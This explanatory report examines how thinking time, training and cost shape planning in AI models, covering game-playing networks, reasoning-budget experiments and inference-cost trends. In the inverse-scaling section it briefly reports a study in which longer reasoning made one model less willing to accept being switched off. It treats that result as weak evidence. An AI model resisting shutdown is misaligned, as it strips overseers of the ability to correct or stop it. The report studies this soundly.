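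The network's learned procedure has limits that more thinking time cannot remove. On purpose-built zigzag levels, in which the player must push boxes along a series of lanes, the network solved boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones however many thinking steps it had. On large boards, a path's signal faded as the path grew, because the network had trained only on small boards, where a stronger signal was unnecessary. Multiplying some of its weights by 1.2, a small adjustment of the kind that training makes, allowed it to solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25.

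The planning structure appears early in training. The connections that make competing directions suppress each other were in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total, and mainly grew stronger after that. Four more networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start, had similar channels and connections. This makes it unlikely that the first network was a fluke, but other designs might solve the game differently. The player sometimes alternates between boxes to save steps, and nobody knows how the network decides when to switch. Moving the player by one square can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason.

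### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a stronger network with no memory between moves. The network is a transformer that handles each square separately, so the researchers could look for information about a future move on the squares that move involves. In positions with a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the activity on the squares of future moves disrupted the network's choice unusually strongly, which indicates that the network uses this information to choose its present move.

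The result concerns a few moves of look-ahead in selected positions and does not show how much of the network's play depends on that look-ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues note that such studies isolate particular mechanisms and do not describe the whole algorithm.

Leela's network cannot continue planning from one pass to the next, as the Sokoban player does while moving in circles, because it has no memory to carry a line of play between passes. But even with the network's internal look-ahead, Leela still benefits from more computation, since it plays far better with tree search than without it.

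## Experiments that vary how long reasoning models think

The Sokoban player can keep improving a plan between moves because its memory lasts from one step to the next. A language model can similarly build on its earlier reasoning by reading back its chain of thought. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 reasoning tokens can therefore do up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence before it answers. Experimenters can limit the number of reasoning tokens, or choose an effort level such as "low" or "high", and measure how the answers change.

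### How training lengthens a chain of thought

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely. If solutions in which the model checks a result or tries another method are correct more often, training strengthens those habits, so the chains of thought get longer and the model uses more compute. When the company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, rewarding only correct answers and a set format, the average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

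Chains of thought can also grow for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Some training methods spread the penalty for a wrong answer evenly over its tokens, so each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 1,000-token one. Training then discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Growing length is therefore evidence of training pressure, but it does not prove that the extra tokens improve the answers.

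OpenAI made this kind of training widely known in September 2024, when it presented the reasoning model o1. Its charts showed o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, with the compute used to answer. In both cases, each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. A month earlier, Snell and colleagues had found that allocating a language model's test-time compute according to each question's difficulty could help more than enlarging the model.

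OpenAI's chart of thinking time measures how much o1 gains from more compute, because the model's weights stay the same and the experimenter sets the budget. The chart of training compute is harder to interpret, because training might have improved o1's answers at a fixed length or taught it to make use of longer chains of thought.

### Better answers or longer thinking

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), estimated how much each of these contributed to Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7. He compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6, which he assumed Anthropic had started from.

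Using data from the research organization Epoch AI, Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote at different thinking budgets. On a logarithmic scale for tokens, the points lay close to a straight line. The older model fell slightly below that line. If B is its score, b is the number of tokens it used, and R(n) is the reasoning model's score on the line at n tokens, the total gain splits into

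[R(b) − B] + [R(n) − R(b)].

The first bracket is the improvement at equal length, and the second is the further improvement from thinking for longer.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, hard competition problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
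| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice mathematics competition | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The gain on MATH required up to 30 times as many tokens, an average of roughly 19 points for every tenfold increase. On GPQA Diamond, longer thinking used more than 10 times as much compute per question.

Ord points out that his conclusion becomes stronger if his assumption about the starting model is wrong. A better starting model would account for some of the gain at equal length, so less of that gain would come from reinforcement learning. He is less sure of the exact shares. Scores cannot rise above 100%, so the line must eventually bend, which matters most on the mock AIME. A curved line changes the figures there, but the gain from longer thinking is still much larger than the gain at equal length.

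Anson Ho and Arden Berg at Epoch AI had credited about half of the improvement to training. They compared the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned off, but Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much working in its answers. On Ord's line for MATH, doubling the length adds about 6 points, roughly as much as the whole gain at equal length. The longer answers, written even with thinking off, are also a sign of training pressure, but a weak one because the two models may differ in other ways.

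The shares do not measure how much training mattered. Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use longer chains of thought productively, so most of the gain from longer thinking probably depended on training too. Sonnet 3.6 might have gained very little from 30 times as many tokens. The figures do show that training without longer thinking produced only a small part of the improvement, and that the rest required more compute on every question. The figures cover one pair of models from one company, and Ord considers it more important to find out what happens between one generation of reasoning models and the next.

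### The same model with different budgets

Ord's tests involve little planning in the sense of choosing a sequence of actions. Several newer experiments involve more, and they vary how long the same model thinks. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tests whether models can solve mazes. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) measures how often models choose a best move at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. In *Sanzaru* (2026), agents with different information play a team game involving a bomb.

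| Test | Model | Least thinking | Intermediate | Most thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes solved | GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| Mazes solved | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| Best moves at tic-tac-toe | GPT-5 nano | 73.1% | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| Best moves at tic-tac-toe | GPT-5 mini | 75.8% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Team games won | Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.4% | 30.6% | 59.7% |

The least thinking means no thinking in the mazes and the team game, and low effort at tic-tac-toe. In the mazes, almost all of the gain came from the first increase in thinking. At tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 mini used 351 tokens per move at low effort and 1,899 at high effort. High effort used two and a half times as many tokens as medium effort but scored only 3.5 points higher, which is within the margin of error.

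Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so a table could store a best move for each one. The GPT-5 models needed hundreds of tokens per move because their training had left them without a complete policy for the game, and thinking partly made up for this.

In the team game, limited thinking mostly helped teams act before time ran out. With thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, 41 of 216 games ran out of time, down from 75 without thinking, but 109 ended with a wrong action, up from 97. Removing the cap nearly doubled the success rate. Success improved most in games where several actions had to remain correct while the bomb changed, rising from 8.3% without thinking to 50.0% without a cap.

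Extra thinking does not help every model. The Claude models all solved between 2 and 6 mazes at every setting, with Sonnet falling from 6 to 2 at low effort. A model that misreads the maze or has no working method for solving it may not benefit from thinking longer.

*DIRECT* (Dao, Ganai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that plan for robots. The planner receives a picture of the scene and an instruction, such as a request to tidy a bookshelf, and breaks the instruction into skills that a separate policy carries out. The researchers ran pairs of planners, one with thinking and one with little or none, on simulated tasks from the VLABench benchmark.

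| Planner | Score with little or no thinking | Score with thinking | Planning time with little or no thinking | Planning time with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 27.2 | 46.1 | 2.1 seconds | 24.1 seconds |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 1.9 seconds | 120.8 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.2 | 64.2 | 1.9 seconds | 15.9 seconds |
| Gemini-ER 1.6 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 2.3 seconds | 7.0 seconds |

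The Gemini rows are the clearest test of thinking time because they compare the same model at different settings. The Qwen row compares two separately trained versions, so training may explain some of the difference. Thinking greatly helped the weaker planners but barely helped the Gemini planners, although their scores left plenty of room for improvement. The Gemini planners' remaining mistakes may come from problems that more thinking can't correct, such as misjudging the scene. Even the smaller Qwen planner did as well or better without thinking on 44% of the tasks, in less than 2% of the time.

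In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the budget or effort level, so the results measure how performance changes with compute, not whether training pushes models to use more compute or whether models seek resources.

### Harder tasks that need more steps

Models may think for longer on harder problems, so the length of their reasoning doesn't show whether the extra thinking helps. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on operating a computer, with a limit of 20 steps per round. When the effort level was raised from low to high within each model, five improved significantly, four stayed about the same and one got worse. Across the ten models, however, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to succeed less often, with a correlation of −0.70. The weaker models may have thought for longer because they were struggling.

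*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), the best-known comparison between language models and conventional planning programs, also does not vary thinking time. It uses 360 new planning problems, 45 in each of eight domains, written in a formal language that lists the objects, the possible actions and the goal. Some are far larger than those in earlier tests, with up to 477 blocks to rearrange. A program checked every plan and accepted any valid one, however long, so the task was satisficing planning.

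| System | Problems solved | Solved with names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, a standard planning program | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of problems in total, but of different kinds. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, where the same actions repeat, while LAMA solved 15. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, LAMA solved 34 and GPT-5 solved 14. The planning programs had one processor core and 30 minutes for each problem, whereas the language models ran on large clusters.

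Corrêa and colleagues ran every language model at its default settings. They think GPT-5's reasoning training probably explains most of its lead over GPT-4.1, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not measure how much additional compute improves performance.

The version with random names is more informative about amortized planning. Renaming the objects and actions does not change which plans work or affect the planning programs, but it removes clues that a language model could otherwise connect with what it learned in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, and still solved 14 fewer. This suggests that stored knowledge had reduced the computation it needed on the original problems. Part of the increase may instead be because random strings usually take more tokens to write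 than ordinary words.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether a model's plans are as short as possible. They gave Gemini 3 Pro towers of blocks and asked it to stack certain blocks on top of each other. In most of their problems, each of these goal blocks starts in a different tower and the bottom one is already on the table. The shortest plan then has

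2 × (number of blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

steps, because it takes two actions to move a block. In one of their simplest examples, seven blocks cover one goal block and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has 22 steps.

Across its successful plans, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, or about 1,000 tokens for that example. The steady ratio suggests that the model followed a known procedure one block at a time, since the tokens needed to search through alternatives would usually grow much faster than the length of the plan. Bohnet and colleagues also read summaries of the model's reasoning, which listed the blocks to clear in order.

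Failures were common at high token counts, but this does not show that thinking longer caused them. The problems that needed the most tokens were also the hardest, and the researchers never gave the same problem different token budgets. When they increased the number of goal blocks, Gemini produced valid plans for about 58% of the problems and the shortest possible plans for 21%, so their description of its plans as close to perfect needs qualification. With two goal blocks in each tower, its plans were valid about as often but were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Gemini seems to have learned an efficient routine for one kind of problem and to use a cruder one when that routine does not fit.

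Even a perfect policy needs more steps for longer tasks. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), a program calls a small language model in a loop to carry out a plan over many passes. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs, with up to 20 disks. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and each added disk roughly doubles that number. Even a system that chose every move without search would need more total computation as the puzzle grew.

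The work of tracking shuffled cups also grows with the list of shuffles. In *LEAPS* (2026), which tests models on very long inputs, a Qwen model limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens ran out while writing down swaps one at a time. Raising the limit from 8,000 tokens sometimes helped on these tasks but made little difference on tests of simple recall.

A model can also use another program to plan. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models translated problems into a formal description, which a planning program then solved. On four sets of problems, GPT-5.4 solved 7% to 49% when it wrote the plans itself and 90% to 100% with the planning program. Gemini 3 Flash solved at least 97% alone and gained nothing from the program. The comparison changes the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, but it shows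 that ordinary software that searches for plans can supply the computation a model needs.

### When longer thinking makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant mathematics or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but as it reasoned longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematics and to about 80% with the code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, and with the code it improved as reasoning grew longer.

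To measure the effect of thinking length, the researchers either asked a model to use a larger or smaller thinking budget, or let it answer each question five times without mentioning a budget and compared its short attempts with its long ones. Changing the budget gives better evidence that length itself matters, because an attempt may be long when the model has already made a mistake and is trying to recover. On logic puzzles with many constraints, larger budgets improved accuracy for several models, but when no budget was mentioned, a model's longer attempts were usually less accurate. In those attempts, the models often tested too many possibilities and doubted correct deductions.

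In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, of which hours of study were the most predictive. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. When the prompt included examples of other students with their grades, the model relied on study hours at every reasoning budget, so a small amount of relevant information corrected an error that more computation had increased.

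Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. They also asked models whether they would object to being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose slightly from 72% to 76% for o3. The questions were multiple-choice, and only Sonnet 4 showed a consistent decline, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do to keep running.

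More thinking can still lower the performance of newer models. In *CLASHarness*, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high effort because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning loops and used up its 20 steps. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a web agent completed 24.3% of its tasks with a budget of 256 thinking tokens, 32.5% with 8,192 and about 26% with 16,384.

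*PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents train other language models, reports mixed results for two Codex models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 at medium effort and 17.2 at high effort, which took nearly twice as many tokens. The medium score had a margin of error of 8.3, so the order could be due to chance. GPT-5.3 Codex scored higher at high effort, which took 2.8 times as many tokens. If the difference between the models is real, longer thinking helped only the later one, and better training would have made extra compute more useful.

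Models can also do badly because they run out of space before they finish. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on school arithmetic problems with a limit on total output length. With 256 tokens, the model answered 87.5% correctly with its thinking mode off and only 18.0% with it on. In thinking mode, 98.6% of its responses were cut off, and the few that it finished were all correct. The two modes became equally accurate only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens. The model can still write a few steps in its answer with thinking mode off, so this compares short working with long working. On easy problems, the model's habit of thinking at length made it depend on compute that it did not otherwise need.

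Searching also needs a minimum number of tokens before it helps. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on questions about company finances, comparing a single call with a system that also plans, checks and repairs its answers. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single call was right 18% of the time and the planning system almost never, because planning used up the tokens it needed to answer. The planning system became the more accurate of the two at a budget somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens.

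### Deciding when to think

A system would need less compute if it could tell which problems benefit from thinking. Dao and colleagues trained a small router that uses the scene and the instruction to decide whether the planner should think. The router takes at most 50 milliseconds. With Gemini 3 Flash, the system scored 64.8 in an average of 8.5 seconds, compared with 64.2 in 15.9 seconds when the planner always thought. The researchers reported the best of many router designs, so the slightly higher score may be luck, but the time saved is large. The web agent completed 32.1% of its tasks when the model chose how much to think, about as many as with the best fixed budget.

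Training can teach a model to stop thinking earlier. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about sound by rewarding the quality of its reasoning as well as its answers. The model reached 76.5% accuracy. When training also penalized overthinking, accuracy was slightly higher, at 77.1%, even with a shorter chain of thought of only 35 to 40 tokens. Like the step penalty for Wang's knapsack agent, this penalty trains the model to use less compute.

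Less thinking does not always save tokens, however. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counted the tokens agents used per solved task, including those used in failed attempts. Higher effort improved completion for both models tested. In the benchmark's "drift" condition, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. Low effort used the most tokens because so many attempts failed. A developer who wanted to complete as many tasks as possible would still choose high effort.

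A model can also use the same compute for several attempts instead of one long one. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* that taking the most common of several answers, or having the model review its own answer, improved accuracy more than raising the thinking budget did.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 7 million parameters that solves visual puzzles by applying the same layers repeatedly. Its accuracy was 38.25% after one round and 40.5% after four, the number used in training. Further rounds added nothing. But running the network on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote raised its accuracy from 29.25% to 40%. A system can therefore still benefit from more compute outside the network after more computation inside it has stopped helping.

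### Planning without written reasoning

The opposite experiment removes the chain of thought and measures how much planning a model can do in a single forward pass. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of the connections and a target at the end of one path, and must name the first point on the way there. All the paths look alike near the centre, so a model can do better than guessing only by tracing the connections. The experiment varies how much planning is needed by changing the length of the paths.

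The researchers trained the models only on the right answers, with paths of one length at a time. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan three steps ahead, and the far larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not train, reached seven with its reasoning turned off and a few solved examples in its prompt. These figures are generous because a model passed if its accuracy was detectably better than guessing for at least one number of paths. Larger models handled more paths much better than smaller models did, but longer paths only slightly better.

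Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the trace from the target back to the centre. After only 20 training updates, these models solved puzzles that needed 20 steps, the most the researchers tried. Much larger models had failed at the problem when they did not write out the steps.

The limit seems to depend partly on how the models learn. Models trained directly on puzzles with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some models trained on five steps could then solve puzzles with up to eight. In earlier work, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long puzzles planned at least 15 steps ahead in a single forward pass. With the mixture, a network can learn a short trace and extend it, whereas training on long puzzles alone gives it no useful signal until the whole procedure works. Better training could therefore let models plan more in a forward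 pass than today's language models do, though the number of layers would still limit how long a problem they could solve.

Training can also teach a model to search at run time. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to find a path through a graph that it could see only one point at a time. A move that looks reasonable may lead to a dead end several moves later. The original model never succeeded with its thinking turned off. A version fine-tuned only on correct paths scored 72.7 percentage points lower than one also trained on failed paths, which taught it when to give up on a path and which earlier point to return to. On Blocksworld, where the model can see the whole problem, the same method added only 13 points. In the hidden graph, the model has to move before it can see what lies beyond the next point, so it could not have worked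 out the whole route by thinking longer at the start.

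## Cost records of deployed models

Experiments with thinking budgets measure what one model gains from more compute. But companies replace their models every few months, and a task that takes a long chain of thought today might take a later model a much shorter one. Prices and token counts collected over several years give some idea of whether newer models need less test-time compute. They are a rough guide, because prices include the provider's profit, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

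### Costs that recur with every use

Ord argues that test-time compute is a heavier burden than training compute because it recurs with every use, so its cost "can't be made up in volume". A $100 million training run adds $1 to the cost of each use if the model is used 100 million times, but only 10 cents if it is used a billion times. If each use also needs a long chain of thought that costs $2, that $2 stays the same even at a billion uses.

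In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord describes how longer thinking makes language models less like software, which is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional customer. Longer thinking also limits how widely a company can offer a new model. With the same chips, a company that uses 100 times as much compute per task can run only a hundredth as many tasks at once.

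Training would reduce the compute a model needs when it answers if it improved answers without lengthening them. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord doubts that reinforcement learning does this efficiently and attributes most of its gains to longer chains of thought. He compares the effects of training and thinking using two charts that OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because accuracy rose only about half as much with training, training compute would have to increase about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking.

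In its February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI accepts that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because the published charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Training methods have also probably improved since o1. In one study at a much smaller scale, a better reinforcement learning method more than doubled the slope.

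### The price of a fixed result

Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of a given result falls over time. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same accuracy with about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. That is equivalent to a fivefold fall per year, the lower end of Epoch AI's very rough trend of 5 to 10 times per year. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first completes it, a tenfold annual fall would reduce the cost to $500 after two years.

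Part of the saving comes from better chips and more efficient software, and part from moving work back into training. Developers can have a large model write good chains of thought and train a smaller one to imitate them. They can also train a model to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Training can therefore lengthen or shorten chains of thought, depending on what developers reward.

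Neither method necessarily removes the chain of thought. A small model that imitates a large model's reasoning still writes out its steps, at a lower cost per token. Ord discusses a more ambitious kind of distillation, in which a new model learns to give the large model's final answers without the reasoning, as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches. In October 2025 he was unsure whether this would work for language models. It might stop helping after a few rounds, or need a larger model at every round.

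Epoch AI observes that models seem to be getting better at reasoning within a single forward pass, which would shorten the chains of reasoning they need. But the improvement may depend on larger models, so a higher cost per token could offset some of the savings from using fewer tokens. There may also be a size below which a model cannot be a good general agent, however well developers distill it. Heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so costs measured on benchmarks may fall faster than costs for practical work.

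Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated each model's price by multiplying the number of tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time. The estimate covered only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and accuracy. To isolate technical progress, they repeated the calculation for models whose weights anyone can download, where competition keeps profits low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

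| Benchmark | Annual fall in price for a fixed score | 90% confidence interval | Fall for open models after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.2-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | Not estimated |

The last column comes closest to measuring the fall in computation, and it shows a much smaller fall than the price does. The result also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model on GPQA Diamond, they found no clear decline. The software estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price increase.

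Epoch AI reported in its review *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the price per token at equal performance had fallen more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That measure does not count the extra tokens that reasoning models write, and Epoch AI considers it imperfect evidence for the cost of a fixed result.

### The price of the best result

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. The two trends are compatible. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the next improvement takes 100 times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much.

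They also estimated how fast scores would have improved if spending had stayed constant. Among the models that offered the best value, this adjustment cut the rate of improvement by almost half on GPQA Diamond and by less than a fifth on the software and mathematics benchmarks. The GPQA result is uncertain because the same adjustment made no difference among the seven models that had set new records, although seven is a very small sample.

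The small effect in mathematics seems to conflict with Ord's finding that longer thinking produced most of Claude Sonnet 3.7's improvement on the same competition problems. But Ord compared two models a few months apart, whereas Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over a year and a half. In their data, a model that cost $0.10 to test did about as well in mathematics as a $1.00 model had three months earlier. Longer thinking may have produced the initial improvement, and later training may then have reproduced it at a much lower cost.

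People who need only a fixed standard of work can make these savings, but anyone who always wants the best answer has to keep paying for longer thinking or larger models. Demand for quality has been strong enough that the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose across the models that Gundlach and colleagues studied, even though the questions were the same and any given score had become much cheaper to reach.

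### Larger tasks or heavier thinking

The cost of running a model may also rise because its tasks are larger. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* and proposes comparing the cost of a model's work with the cost of paying a person to do it.

Suppose a software engineer earns $120 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $12. If its successor completes a four-hour task for $48, the cost per task has quadrupled but is still 10% of the engineer's pay for the same work. Developers could repeat that improvement many times without making the model more expensive than the engineer. If the successor instead costs $240 for the four-hour task, the share rises to 50%, and another such increase would make the model more expensive than the engineer. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for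 this second kind of increase.

Greenblatt expected the cost of a model's work to rise in proportion to the length of the task at first, then much faster as the model approaches its limit. With a better model, cost would stay proportional up to longer tasks. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with some exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He illustrated the argument with invented data, so his graphs are not evidence for it.

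In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord looked for the answer in a chart from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. The chart plots each model's "time horizon" against the money spent on each task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Ord could not simply use METR's total spending, because METR keeps running a model until its performance levels off and sometimes spends far more than it needs to.

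Ord divided the cost of a task by the hours it would take a person. On METR's chart, the best human rate was about $120 an hour.

| Model | Cost per hour of human work on shorter tasks | Cost per hour near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

GPT-5's lower rate is for tasks of about 45 minutes and its higher rate is for tasks of two hours, so the shorter task costs about $10 and the longer one about $240. The two-hour task is less than three times as long but costs roughly 25 times as much, which is heavier thinking by Greenblatt's definition. Ord suspected that METR's provisional prices for OpenAI's models were too high, but an error that raised all of GPT-5's prices by the same factor would not change this ratio.

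These steep increases within a model are consistent with Greenblatt's account, since he also expects poor returns near a model's limit. He and Ord disagree about what happens from one model to the next. Ord found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their cheapest point, and concluded that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending. But the correlation was weak. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the much later Grok 4, for example, had the same lowest rate of 40 cents an hour. Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, and in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* he later called his evidence a weak and noisy trend.

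A reader of Greenblatt's essay suggested comparing how fast costs and time horizons double. If costs double faster than time horizons, models are becoming more expensive relative to people. The comparison would have to use the smallest budget at which each model reaches its horizon, so that wasteful test runs do not inflate the costs.

In July 2026, METR (2026) reviewed several ways to make such comparisons. It doubts that a single efficiency figure can usually describe progress, because new models often achieve results that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price, rather than just doing the same work at a fraction of the old cost. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which METR cites, found that gains between generations come mainly from reaching more tasks and completing them more reliably, rather than from greater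 efficiency. Another study METR cites, on multi-step cyberattacks, found both kinds of gain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a reply to Ord, reports that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens. Beyond that point, customers cannot get the same model to do harder tasks by paying for more thinking. Better training raises this limit, which creates new uses for test-time compute. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that these harder tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning does not seem to fit many more steps into each forward pass.

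Some tasks have no natural finishing point. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) examines a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR proposes finding the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent. On a task like this, a better agent can keep using compute to make further improvements for as long as they are worth the cost.

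### Training a model for repeated attempts

Developers who know that a model will use a lot of test-time compute can train it differently. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied models that make several attempts at each problem and succeed if at least one is correct. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and making k attempts takes about 2Nk operations for each token of the answer. With a fixed compute budget for answering, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts.

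The usual rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. It gives the best model for a training budget but ignores the cost of using it. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 versions of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Both of their methods recommended much smaller models trained on far more data. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they compared models with the same budgets for training and use:

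| | Smaller model | Model trained by the usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 million | 455 million |
| Training tokens per parameter | about 3,100 | about 21 |
| Attempts within the budget | 27 | 2.2 |
| Success rate | 49.9% | 27.3% |

The smaller models did better on all eight tests, but several of the success rates were very low, and the largest model in the study was tiny by commercial standards. When the researchers trained the models further on three of the tasks, the designs calculated from the formulas were somewhat less extreme, but the smaller models still did better. The measure also assumes that someone can recognize a correct attempt. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an attempt is correct. Elsewhere, according to earlier research that METR quotes, common ways of choosing among attempts stop improving after several hundred attempts.

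In Jones's Hex experiments, more training allowed a program to reach a fixed standard with less search. Roberts and colleagues instead fixed the compute available during use and looked for the highest accuracy. The best plan is then to put the training compute into a small model, which needs less compute per attempt, so the system can search more by making more attempts.

Developers had already moved partway toward training small models on more data per parameter, simply to reduce the cost of each answer. The smallest Llama 2 model was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, and a later Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on nearly 900. Such models suit repeated attempts, even though their developers may have had single answers in mind.

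### Whether total use grows

Total test-time compute is the number of tasks multiplied by the average compute per task. When the compute needed for a fixed result falls to a third in a year, the total can still rise if people run more than three times as many tasks or move to tasks that need more compute.

There is good evidence that the cost of a fixed result has fallen, but much weaker evidence that total use has risen as a consequence. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) claims that each tenfold fall in cost enlarges the market more than tenfold, so that total energy use rises even as the energy per token falls. The paper likens this to the effect of James Watt's steam engine, but that comparison doesn't measure total use. Falling prices don't settle the question either, because they don't show how many tokens were bought. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million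 tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026, while o1-pro, a reasoning model, cost $150 per million input tokens. This range shows that some developers expected customers to pay far more for better answers.

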